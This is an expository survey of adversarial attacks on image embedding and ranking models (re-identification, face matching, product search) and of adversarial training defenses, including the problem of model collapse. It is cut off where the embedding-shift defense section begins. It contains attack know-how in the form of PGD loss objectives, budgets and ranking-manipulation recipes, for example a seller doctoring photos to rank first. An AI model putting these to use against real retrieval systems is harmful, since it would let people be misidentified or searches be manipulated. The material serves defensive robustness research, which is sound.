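# Adversarial training for image embedding models and its effect on transferred ranking attacks

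## How embedding models rank images, and how attacks on rankings are made and scored

An image embedding model is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) so that pictures of the same object, person or place get vectors close to each other. Applications include product search by photo, face matching, person re-identification (finding one pedestrian in the footage of several cameras) and visual place recognition (locating a robot by finding the most similar photo in a database of known locations). In each case the system compares a query image with a stored gallery and ranks the gallery images by their distance from the query.

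An attacker can change that order with an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice but that moves the image's vector a long way. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the developer computes such perturbations during training and teaches the model to rank correctly despite them. Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, and applying it to rankings causes difficulties. Its value also depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights and can compute a perturbation directly against it. An attacker without the weights may have to compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it still works on the target.

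### Embeddings and the triplet loss

An image's embedding is the vector that a model assigns to it. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a face-recognition system at Google whose basic method later retrieval work has largely kept. The network maps a face photo to 128 numbers and rescales the result to length one, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one and any two are at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance. To check whether two photos show the same person, the system compares the distance between their embeddings with a threshold. To identify someone, it looks up the nearest neighbours of their photo's embedding.

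Ranking images by embedding distance doesn't require a fixed list of classes, which is the main reason for doing it. Most people in a camera network's gallery never appeared in the training data, and the standard benchmarks for re-identification, birds and cars reproduce this by using entirely different classes for training and testing. Many re-identification models train with a classification layer, but the system discards that layer afterwards and keeps only the part that produces embeddings. An attack on such a system therefore has to target distances, because there is no class prediction to change.

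Training uses triplets. A triplet consists of an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ (a second image of the same class) and a negative $n$ (an image of another class). With $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; \text{margin} + d(a,p) - d(a,n)).$$

The loss is zero when the negative's distance from the anchor image exceeds the positive's by at least the margin. Schroff and colleagues set the margin to 0.2 and used squared distances. Much of the work on robust ranking also uses 0.2 but with unsquared distances, so the two margins are not equivalent.

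An attack on one image of a triplet can reverse the ranking of the other two. Suppose the three embeddings lie on a circle of radius one, a flat slice through the centre of the sphere, with the anchor at 0 degrees, the positive at 30 degrees on one side and the negative at 60 degrees on the other. The straight-line distances are $d(a,p) = 0.52$ and $d(a,n) = 1.00$, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is $\max(0,\, 0.2 + 0.52 - 1.00) = 0$. An attacker then perturbs the anchor image so that its embedding moves 40 degrees towards the negative. The distances become $d(a,p) = 1.15$ and $d(a,n) = 0.35$, and the loss rises to $0.2 + 1.15 - 0.35 = 1.00$. If the anchor is the query and the other two images are the gallery, the negative now ranks first, although the attacker changed only the query.

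Two quantities from this example matter for the defenses. The triplet's hardness, $d(a,p) - d(a,n)$, rose from −0.48 to 0.80. The embedding shift, the distance between the anchor image's old and new embeddings, was 0.68, about a third of the largest shift possible on the sphere.

A triplet with zero loss also has zero gradient, so the model learns nothing from it. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched each training batch, typically about 1,800 images, for negatives that still violated the margin. In *Deep Adversarial Metric Learning* (2018), Duan, Zheng and colleagues trained a second network to generate hard negatives from easy ones. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, this method is meant to improve ordinary retrieval, not to defend against perturbed images.

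### Recall@1 and mean average precision

The most common score for a ranking is Recall@1 (R@1), the share of queries whose nearest gallery image is a correct match. The name can be confusing because recall in classical information retrieval is the fraction of all correct items that the search has found. By that definition, as *STIR* (2023), a paper on re-ranking search results, points out, recall at the first position could never exceed one third if the gallery held three correct images. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) relabels the score Precision@1 in its tables, and re-identification papers call it Rank-1.

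Rank-1 (R@1) depends only on the first image in the list. *Person Re-identification* (2016), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason for also reporting mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision for one query, one finds, for each correct image, the fraction of images up to and including that one that are correct, then averages these fractions. mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. If a query's three correct matches in the gallery are at positions 1, 3 and 6, its average precision is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72$. If they are at positions 1, 40 and 50, it is 0.37, although R@1 is 100% in both cases.

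An attacker, however, can bring R@1 to zero more easily than mAP. If a single wrong image ranks above all three correct ones, R@1 for that query is zero, but the correct matches are still at positions 2, 3 and 4, and the average precision is 0.64. An mAP near zero is therefore a much stronger result for the attacker than an R@1 near zero, because it means that the correct matches no longer appear in the visible part of the list.

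### The perturbation budget, projected gradient descent and the min-max problem

Researchers keep a perturbation hard to see by limiting it to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, as a fraction of the full range. Digital images have 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels. Budgets in this literature run from 1/255 to 16/255 for photographs, and up to 77/255 for the simple grey images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Robustness figures measured at different budgets are therefore hard to compare.

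Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a score $L$ that is high when the model fails, computes how $L$ changes with each pixel, and takes a small step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

Because of the sign function, each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$, the attack is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is faster but weaker. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used 32 steps of 1/255 for a budget of 8/255. A pixel can reach the edge in eight steps, and the other 24 allow it to move back if the gradient changes direction.

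The choice of $L$ is less innocent than it looks. One might think of simply maximising the triplet loss on the query. But in the example above the unattacked triplet has a loss of exactly zero, and so a gradient of zero, and an attack that starts from the clean image never gets going. The queries on which the model is most confident would then look robust when the attack has in fact done nothing. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, avoid this by dropping the cut-off at zero. Their attack climbs the raw quantity

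$$s(x') = m + \min_{p} d(x',p) - \min_{n} d(x',n),$$

where $p$ runs over all correct gallery images and $n$ over the five wrong ones nearest to the clean query. The query loses its correct top result once the nearest wrong image is closer than the nearest correct one, that is, once $s$ exceeds $m$. They then count successes on the real ranking of the whole gallery, and not on $s$, which is only a stand-in.

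Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$, except that the model trains on $x+\delta$. Training keeps changing the weights, so the developer has to recompute the perturbations at every step.

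Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the support for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were nearly all alike, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, so a model that resists PGD would resist them too. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers and does not guarantee that the conjecture holds. Researchers who test classifiers now use AutoAttack, a stronger and more standardised evaluation. The robustness figures for ranking models are also all empirical and measure only how a model performed against the attacks that researchers tried.

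The formula also contains a label $y$, which has no obvious equivalent in metric learning (the training of embeddings by distance). *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) explains that the closest thing to a label is the centre of the image's class among the embeddings, which keeps moving until training ends. The loss also depends on several images at once. A developer therefore has to decide which images of a triplet to perturb, and in what direction, before the inner problem is defined. The formula in that paper perturbs all three. Most of the differences between the defenses result from this decision.

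### White-box and transferred attacks

PGD needs gradients, and gradients need the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has the weights of the model under attack and computes the perturbation with its gradients. In a transferred attack the attacker computes the perturbation on some other model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target. (Attackers can also send a system many queries and adjust the image according to the answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, used this approach to reorder the top results of JD SnapShop, a commercial product search. That needs access to the running system, which a transferred attack does not.)

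White-box attacks can reduce an undefended model's retrieval accuracy to almost zero. In *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard re-identification model (ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network) on the Market-1501 benchmark. They used a PGD variant that pushes the query away from images of the same person and towards those of the most distant other person. With perturbations of up to 8/255, Rank-1 fell from 92.01% to 0.17%, and mAP fell from 78.49% to 0.20%. The drop in mAP is more informative, for the reason given above.

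Newer, more accurate models have not changed this. Kira and colleagues tested SuperVLAD and BoQ, two place-recognition models that build on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. Their attacker has the weights and the stored gallery embeddings but can alter only the query. At a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, neither model scored above 0.2% R@1 on any of four benchmarks.

How much weaker a transferred attack is than a white-box one depends on how similar the source and target models are and, if the target was adversarially trained, on the effect of that training. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their robust classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against transferred attacks. A defense's measured robustness can therefore depend a good deal on which attacker the evaluation assumes.

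### Raising and lowering chosen images

An attacker may want to move particular images up or down the ranking, rather than just spoil the search. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defines four such attacks, and most later evaluations of robust ranking models build on them. In a candidate attack, the attacker perturbs a gallery image to raise (CA+) or lower (CA−) its rank for certain queries. In a query attack, the attacker perturbs the query to raise (QA+) or lower (QA−) the rank of certain gallery images. For example, a seller on a shopping site who doctors a photo of their own product to make it rank first is making a CA+ attack, while a middleman who intercepts customers' search photos could make either kind of query attack.

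A rank is a whole number and has no gradient, so each attack needs a substitute. For CA+ it is a sum of triplet-like terms,

$$L_{\mathrm{CA+}} = \sum_{q}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; d(q,\tilde c) - d(q,x)\big),$$

where $\tilde c$ is the perturbed candidate, $q$ runs over the chosen queries and $x$ over the gallery. Each term is positive as long as some other image $x$ is closer to the query than the candidate is, and PGD, now going downhill, removes as many of these terms as it can. Here the cut-off at zero does no harm, because the loss starts high and reaches zero only when the attacker has succeeded. CA− swaps the two distances, and the query attacks use the same expressions with the perturbation on $q$.

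An attack is scored by the target's position as a percentage of the gallery's length, with 0% at the top. For CA+ and QA+, the experimenters pick targets at random, so these start at around 50% on average. For CA− and QA−, they pick targets from the top 1%, reasoning that an attacker would want to push down an image that ranks well rather than one that nobody sees.

On CARS, a benchmark of car photos, an undefended ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) has almost no resistance to attacks at 2/255. Mo Zhou and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that, for one chosen query, CA+ raises a random image to 0.5% and CA− lowers a top image to 99.6%. Raising an image for several queries at once is harder, and CA+ reaches only 26.6% with ten random queries. They say this is mainly because no point can be close to two queries that are far from each other. CA− works almost as well with ten queries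 as with one, lowering the image to 98.6%, partly because the ten queries in that test all resemble the candidate and so lie near one another.

Query attacks can be noticeable because they also change the rest of the results. If the attacker perturbs a photo of a lamp to promote one product, the other results may turn into shelves and toasters. The same group added a penalty that holds the original top results in place, which greatly weakens the attack. On MNIST at 77/255, QA− moves a top image down to 83.8% in the ranking without the penalty, but only to 2.7% with it. The near-total success of query attacks in robustness tables therefore applies to attackers who don't try to keep the other results unchanged.

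### The deep mis-ranking attack

For re-identification, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, took a different route. They trained a generator, a network that takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it, so that the attacker does the optimisation once and not again for every picture. The core of its training objective is a triplet loss turned upside down:

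$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_{n} \|f(\hat x)-f(\hat n)\|^2 - \min_{p} \|f(\hat x)-f(\hat p)\|^2 + \Delta\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the re-identification model, hats mark perturbed images, $n$ runs over images of other people in the batch, $p$ runs over other images of the same person, and $\Delta$ is a margin. The expression selects the most distant image of another person and the closest image of the same person, which are the easiest pairs for the model to get right. When the expression reaches zero, even that image of another person is closer than the best true match. The full objective adds a term for fooling the classification layer, a term for visual similarity to the original, and a discriminator network trained to distinguish perturbed images from real ones.

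At a budget of 16/255, Rank-1 on Market-1501 fell to between 0.9% and 5.0% for ten re-identification systems that had scored between 73.0% and 91.8% before. AlignedReID, which compares body parts as well as whole figures, went from 91.8% to 1.4%. The ranking objective made the attack on this system stronger. A conventional misclassification loss left Rank-1 at 28.5%, while the mis-ranking term alone lowered it to 4.5%, and combining that term with a revised misclassification loss lowered it to 1.4%. With a smaller budget of 10/255, Rank-1 was still 24.4%. That is not an especially strong white-box attack by present standards, since plain PGD with a suitable distance objective gave a lower Rank-1 at 8/255 in the 2025 ResNet-50 result above.

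The paper's transfer experiments are of more lasting interest. Wang and colleagues trained the generator against AlignedReID, then applied its perturbations to three other systems on the same benchmark.

| Target system | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, white-box attack | Rank-1, transferred from AlignedReID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 88.6 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| HACNN | 90.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| LSRO | 89.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 |

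The transferred perturbations seriously damage undefended models, but they leave 6 to 19 times as many correct top results as the white-box ones. Changing the dataset has a similar effect. A generator trained on another benchmark, CUHK03, left AlignedReID with 34.3% on Market-1501, against 1.4% for the white-box attack. Wang and colleagues describe their cross-dataset attack as almost as successful as the white-box one, which is fair for the transfer from Market-1501 to CUHK03 (4.9% against 1.4%) but hardly for the transfer from CUHK03 to Market-1501.

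### The Empirical Robustness Score

With so many attacks about, a defense that does well against one of them may do badly against the next. In their 2021 paper on attack and defense, Mo Zhou and colleagues proposed a single number, the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), which averages a model's resistance to nine attacks, all of them white-box. ERS includes the four attacks with a chosen target in their easiest form, with one query or one candidate and no penalty for side effects. The other five all perturb the query:

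- The targeted mismatch attack (TMA) pulls the query's embedding towards that of a randomly chosen image.
- The embedding shift attack (ES) pushes the query's embedding as far as possible from where it was, in any direction.
- Learning-to-misrank (LTM) is the mis-ranking objective of Wang and colleagues, with PGD in place of the generator.
- Greedy top-1 misranking (GTM) pulls the query towards the nearest wrong image.
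- Greedy top-1 translocation (GTT) tries to push the original top result out of the first four.

ES gives two measurements, the size of the embedding shift and the R@1 that remains after it, which brings the total to ten. Their units differ, so each is put on a scale from 0 (no resistance) to 100. A CA+ target starts at about 50%, so its final percentile $z$ is doubled, which gives 100 when the attack achieves nothing. A CA− target starts near 0%, and its score is $100 - z$. TMA's final cosine similarity is normally between 0 and 1, and its score is $100(1-z)$. The embedding shift is at most 2, and its score is $100(1 - z/2)$. The remaining four measurements are already percentages.

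The table gives a worked example of this for two ResNet-18 models on CUB, a benchmark of bird photographs, at a budget of 8/255. One model has no defense, and the other was trained with anti-collapse triplet training, in which the attack pulls the positive and the negative together and the model learns to separate them again.

| Measurement | Conversion | No defense: raw value | Score | Anti-collapse: raw value | Score |
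|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+, percentile | $2z$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| CA−, percentile | $100-z$ | 100.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 62.3 |
| QA+, percentile | $2z$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 30.2 |
| QA−, percentile | $100-z$ | 99.9 | 0.1 | 32.2 | 67.8 |
| TMA, cosine similarity | $100(1-z)$ | 0.883 | 11.7 | 0.472 | 52.8 |
| ES, embedding shift | $100(1-z/2)$ | 1.762 | 11.9 | 0.821 | 58.95 |
| ES, R@1 | $z$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
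| LTM, R@1 | $z$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GTM, R@1 | $z$ | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| GTT, top result still in first four | $z$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ERS (mean of the ten) | | | 3.8 | | 33.9 |

The defended model's ten scores add up to 339.45, which gives the published average of 33.9. That is nine times the undefended model's score, so the defense clearly has an effect. But 303 of the 339 points come from the first six rows, which measure how far things move. The last four rows measure whether the search still returns the right image, and they average 9.1, so a score of 33.9 does not mean that a third of searches survive. The last four scores are low partly because the defended model's R@1 on clean images is only 27.5%, against 53.9% without the defense, which leaves fewer correct results to preserve under attack. The two models score almost the same on GTM, presumably because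 the nearest wrong image often has correct ones close by.

The rows about movement also give high scores to a model whose embeddings all lie in nearly the same place, because an attack cannot shift them far. One example in the published CUB results is a model trained on its own shifted embeddings with a different way of sampling negatives. Its largest embedding shift is 0.013, which scores 99 out of 100, yet TMA reaches a cosine similarity of 1.000 with random targets. Since the attack can barely move the query, the query and the random targets must have had nearly the same embedding before it began. The model's clean R@1 is 6.3%, but its ERS is 20.6, against 4.3 for the undefended model with the same sampling.

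## Why standard adversarial training collapses with metric-learning losses

The obvious way to defend a ranking model is to put the triplet loss into the min-max formula, so that the attack raises each triplet's loss as much as it can. Mo Zhou and colleagues tried this for the 2020 paper in which they defined the four ranking attacks, but the training loss diverged. They suspected that the perturbed images were too "strong". Their 2021 paper attributed the failure to excessively hard training images and called it model collapse, meaning that the embeddings of different classes become so close together that the ranking is meaningless.

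Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, measured this collapse on the CUB bird photographs. They tracked the average distance between images in a batch and separability, which they define as $d(a,n) - d(a,p)$ divided by that average. In ordinary training, the average distance held up and separability grew. In standard adversarial training, the average distance dropped sharply and separability fluctuated around zero, often well below it.

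They also trained three models with stronger attacks but without the safeguard that their own method, CA-TRIDE, uses against collapse. On clean images, R@1 was 58.9% for the undefended model and 34.9% for the full method with its safeguard. Without the safeguard, it was 7.8% when the attack perturbed only the anchor, 4.4% when it perturbed the positive and the negative, and 0.8% when it alternated between these two attacks. The model with 0.8% had learned nothing that helps retrieval, since the CUB test set has 5,924 images in 100 classes and a random order would put a correct image first about 1% of the time.

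Some designs perturb only one image of each pair or triplet, as *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) does. The anchor-only result shows that this limit doesn't prevent collapse by itself.

### Why shrinking every distance lowers the loss

If an attack leaves a triplet with $d(a,p) = 0.9$ and $d(a,n) = 0.5$, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is $0.2 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.6$. If the network instead sends every image to the same point, both distances are zero and the loss is $0.2 + 0 - 0 = 0.2$. The loss is a third as large, even though the network can no longer rank images.

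Training doesn't have to jump to that solution, because every small step towards it also pays. If the network multiplies all distances by a factor $s$, the loss of a triplet with hardness $H = d(a,p) - d(a,n)$ becomes

$$L(s) = \max(0,\; \text{margin} + sH).$$

For the attacked triplet, $H$ is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6 at full size, 0.4 at half size and 0.2 when the triplet has shrunk to a single point. Wherever the loss is above zero, its slope with respect to $s$ is $H$, so shrinking the triplet lowers the loss if its hardness is positive and raises it if its hardness is negative. If the two distances were swapped, so that the model ranked the triplet correctly, the loss would stay at zero down to half size and then rise towards 0.2.

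In ordinary training, correctly ranked triplets that still fall within the margin keep the embeddings from collapsing together. An attacker who maximises the loss removes most of these triplets. On CUB, an attack at 8/255 moves the embeddings of an undefended ResNet-18 by an average of 1.76, out of a maximum of 2. Shifts that large can give almost any triplet positive hardness, meaning that it is misranked. Shrinking the distances between embeddings then lowers the loss for nearly the whole batch.

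Although these embeddings have length one, the distances between them can still shrink if all the vectors turn towards the same point on the sphere. Recomputing the attack at each step does not help. Once all images share one embedding, the loss equals the margin, and no perturbation can change it as long as the perturbed images still do.

A model does better than a collapsed one only if its average loss under attack is below the margin. Roughly, this means it must still rank most triplets correctly under the strongest attack. It isn't clear that a ResNet-18 can do this on CUB at 8/255. Even the full method of Tian and colleagues returns a wrong first image for nearly four out of five queries under an embedding shift attack, though that is a stricter test than ranking the average triplet.

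Later defenses weaken this incentive to collapse. In anti-collapse triplet training, the attack can at worst make the positive and the negative coincide. The loss then equals the margin, which is also the loss of a collapsed model, so collapsing gives no lower loss than the worst attack does. CA-TRIDE limits how hard its attack can make the triplets.

Another option is to keep a loss on the clean images. Suppose the clean version of the example triplet has $d(a,p) = 0.5$ and $d(a,n) = 0.9$, and training adds its loss to that of the attacked version with equal weight. The total loss falls from 0.6 at full size to 0.4 when all distances are halved. Shrinking the distances further leaves the total at 0.4, because the clean triplet's loss rises as much as the attacked triplet's loss falls. Keeping the clean loss therefore only removes the incentive to shrink the distances below half size.

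There is some evidence that this kind of training can work. Kira and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained place-recognition models with a ranking loss on attacked queries and the models' original loss on clean images, raising the attack budget to 4/255 over five epochs. Their baseline was plain adversarial training with only a hinge loss. It lowered SuperVLAD's average clean R@1 on four benchmarks from 84.2% to 61.7%, which is a heavy loss but not a collapse. Under attack at 2/255, the model's R@1 was 46.4%, compared with 0% for the original. It is hard to say how much the clean loss helps prevent collapse, because the baseline also started from pretrained models, used a smaller budget than the CUB experiments and attacked only the query. Plain min-max training therefore has a strong tendency to collapse, but it does not necessarily do so with every ranking loss.

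### Collapse from hard negatives without an attacker

Metric learning had this problem before adversarial training was applied to it. FaceNet (Schroff et al., 2015) reported that choosing the hardest negatives could collapse the model early in training, and instead used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin. The formula above suggests why this helps. A semi-hard triplet has a loss above zero and a hardness below zero, so shrinking the embedding space increases its loss.

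*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives an explanation based on gradients. FaceNet uses squared distances, whose gradients are proportional to the distance. In a triplet with the positive at distance 0.9 and the negative at 0.5, the pull on the positive has strength 1.8 and the push on the negative has strength 1.0. The pull is stronger in every hard triplet. With unsquared distances, both have strength one, which removes the imbalance. However, the loss is still lower when the embeddings are at a smaller scale, and adversarial training still collapses. The paper also introduced distance-weighted sampling, which draws negatives evenly from the whole range of distances instead of taking the hardest.

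Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues argued in *Hard Negative Examples Are Hard, but Useful* (2020) that hard negatives are the cases a model most needs to learn, and that the problem is the loss function. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, their loss only pushes the negative away and doesn't pull the positive closer. Collapse is then the worst possible solution for these triplets, because it puts the anchor and the negative at the same point.

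However, hard-negative mining doesn't always fail. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) compares FaceNet, where it failed with thousands of images per batch, with work by Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), where it succeeded with 72. Both used 128-dimensional embeddings. The paper proposes that collapse is likely when the batch has many more images than the embedding has dimensions, and unlikely when it has fewer. Two studies that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for this rule, though it makes sense that a bigger batch contains harder negatives.

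Even if the rule holds for mining, it does not protect against an attack. Tian and colleagues used batches of 112 images and 512-dimensional embeddings, well within the rule's safe range, but their models still collapsed. A small batch is no safer than a large one under attack, because an attack turns easy triplets into hard ones, while mining can only find hard triplets already in the batch.

### Why fixed labels make collapse less likely

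A classifier trained on perturbed images is scored against fixed labels, which don't move closer together when its outputs do. A collapsed classifier, which gives the same output for every image, therefore has a high loss. With ten equally common classes, its lowest possible cross-entropy loss is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, reached by assigning each class a probability of 10%. With 100 such classes, the lowest possible loss is 4.61. By comparison, a classifier that puts 90% on the right class has a loss of about 0.11.

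In metric learning, the target for an anchor image is the embedding of another image. The same network produces both embeddings, so an update that moves the anchor can also move the target. If the network collapses, mapping every image to the same point, the loss equals the margin regardless of the number of classes. The margin is usually 0.2, compared with a worst possible loss of 2.2.

Classifiers can collapse under adversarial training too, so they differ from embedding models only in degree. If an attacked classifier puts only 1% on the right class, its loss is 4.61, whereas a constant output that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that some of their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image. Networks with more capacity learned properly.

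A classifier also recovers from collapse more easily than an embedding model. When its output is constant, raising the score of the correct label on even a few images immediately lowers the loss, and the label determines which score to raise. There is no such direction when an embedding model maps every image to the same point. If the anchor moves away from the point where the positive and the negative both lie, its distance to each grows equally and the loss doesn't change. Moving one image away lowers the loss in triplets where it is the negative and raises it in those where it is the positive. The loss falls only when a whole class moves together, and an attacker can undo that as long as a perturbation shifts an image's embedding farther than the class has moved.

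### A single point, crowded classes or a smaller space

Papers use "collapse" for several conditions, some much more serious than others. In the plainest case, the one in the derivation, all embeddings end up at one point. The average distance between embeddings falls towards zero, the cosine similarity of any two images approaches one, and R@1 drops to chance. The training loss also settles at the margin, which a developer can see without running a test.

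Crowding is a milder failure in which some classes drift close together or overlap while the embeddings as a whole remain spread out, so the average distance may look normal. One sign is that the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance between them is near one, which means that images of the same class are hardly closer together than images of different classes.

Crowding can occur with no attack and with good retrieval. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Collapse Loss for Deep Metric Learning Based on Coding Rate Metric*, studied methods that represent each class by a learned vector, its proxy. (Their loss has nothing to do with anti-collapse triplets, despite the name.) They measured the spread of the proxies with a coding rate,

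$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,S\Big),$$

where $S$ holds the cosine similarities between the $n$ proxies, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is here a precision, set to 0.5. The rate is high when the proxies are at right angles to one another and low when they point the same way. On CUB, the established ProxyAnchor method had a rate of 57.5 at its best R@1, against 60.1 with the new loss. Jiang and colleagues call the decline in ProxyAnchor's rate during training a collapse. But if all the proxies coincided, the formula would give about 4, and ProxyAnchor's R@1 on CUB with this network is 68.4%. This is a long way from what happens in adversarial training.

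"Class-collapsing" is a separate kind of collapse, in which the images of one class merge. *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* (2020) finds that margin-based losses have many optimal solutions on clean data, but that with noise the optimum is a degenerate embedding. Merging within a class pushes the ratio towards zero, whereas crowding between classes pushes it towards one.

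The whole embedding space can also shrink. If every distance falls by the same factor, the gallery order and R@1 stay the same, but every measurement in absolute units changes. In the defended CUB model of Tian and colleagues, for example, the average distance is 0.287 between classes and 0.226 within them, a ratio of 0.79. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would be about 1.41 apart, so the whole test set sits in a small patch of the sphere. The model's R@1 is nevertheless 34.9%, higher than the 27.5% of the anti-collapse model, whose embeddings are much more spread out.

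Shrinkage makes embedding shifts hard to interpret. The largest shift an attack achieves on this model is 0.16, about a fifth of the 0.82 on the anti-collapse model, but it is more than half the average distance between this model's classes. On SOP, a benchmark of product photos, the same method has a shift of 0.14 and a between-class distance of 0.664, so an attack covers only about a fifth of that distance. The SOP model is far more robust, even though the two shifts are almost equal. Shifts should therefore be divided by the average distance, as Tian and colleagues do when they plot shifts during training. Kira and colleagues avoid the question of scale by checking how closely each image's nearest neighbours match those in the original model.

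### How collapse can pass for robustness

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues noted that a model can reduce the embedding shift by "shrinking" the embedding space. The CUB model mentioned earlier shows how much this can distort the ERS. It scores 20.6 although its embeddings nearly coincide. That model trained on embedding-shifted triplets, whose images an attack has perturbed to move their embeddings as far as possible from the originals. A second ResNet-18 with the same distance-weighted sampling trained on anti-collapse triplets. Its clean R@1 is 18.5%, compared with 6.3% for the first, but its ERS is only 12.6.

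The published raw values and the conversion rules show where the points come from.

| Measurement | Embedding-shifted: raw value | Score | Anti-collapse: raw value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+, percentile | 7.3 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| CA−, percentile | 99.2 | 0.8 | 95.3 | 4.7 |
| QA+, percentile | 8.1 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| QA−, percentile | 29.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| TMA, cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.517 | 48.3 |
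| ES, embedding shift | 0.013 | 99.35 | 1.698 | 15.1 |
| ES, R@1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| LTM, R@1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GTM, R@1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GTT, top result still in first four | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | | 206.25 | | 126.1 |
| ERS | | 20.6 | | 12.6 |

The embedding shift accounts for 99.35 of the embedding-shifted model's 206.25 points, and the QA− attack for another 71.0, which together make up 83% of the total. The other eight rows average 4.5 for this model and 13.6 for the anti-collapse one, which reverses the order of the two models.

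The TMA row is the clearest sign of the collapse. Together with the shift of 0.013, it implies that the query and its random target are within about 0.045 of each other before the attack. For a typical triplet, the anchor's distances to the positive and the negative can then differ by at most 0.045, so the loss is within 0.045 of the margin, almost exactly the value derived for a collapsed model. The collapse is not quite complete, because an R@1 of 6.3% is still several times chance, so the tiny differences in distance still carry some information about the order.

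They also make the order easy to upset. The CA− attack moves an image from the top 1% of the list to the 99.2nd percentile, even though perturbations barely move the embeddings. QA− reaches only the 29th percentile, perhaps because the embeddings vary in so few directions that no query position would rank a chosen image last. R@1 is 2.6% or less under each of the three attacks for which it is measured, so a user would see no benefit from those 71 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the full results that anti-collapse triplets do better in virtually any setting. This pair is the only exception by ERS, and it looks like an artefact of the score.

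Tian and colleagues responded to problems with ERS by proposing a score that omits both the embedding shift and TMA. Their reason for dropping the shift is sound, since a small shift doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. Their case against TMA is weaker. They argue that TMA uses cosine similarity while the models learn Euclidean distances, and that more robust models tend to do worse on it. But for embeddings of length one the two measures are equivalent, because $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$. The between-class distance of 0.287 in their CUB model therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96 before any attack, compared with 0.97 after it. For SOP, the similarity is 0.78 before and 0.80 after. Most of the poor TMA result is thus already present in the shrunken embedding space before the attack.

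Dropping both rows removes the largest score gain from collapse and also the clearest sign of it. In the table, the remaining eight ERS rows average 13.4 for the embedding-shifted model and 7.8 for the anti-collapse model, so the embedding-shifted model would still score higher even though it has nearly collapsed.

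## Training against the largest embedding shift

The first ranking defense that trained without diverging appeared in the same 2020 paper in which the plain min-max version had failed. Zhou and colleagues also objected that the min-max version would require a developer to train against each of the four ranking attacks separately, so they looked for something the attacks have in common. CA+ moves a candidate's embedding towards a query and CA− moves it away, but both have to move it some distance before the order changes. If perturbations can't move embeddings far, all four attacks should become weaker.

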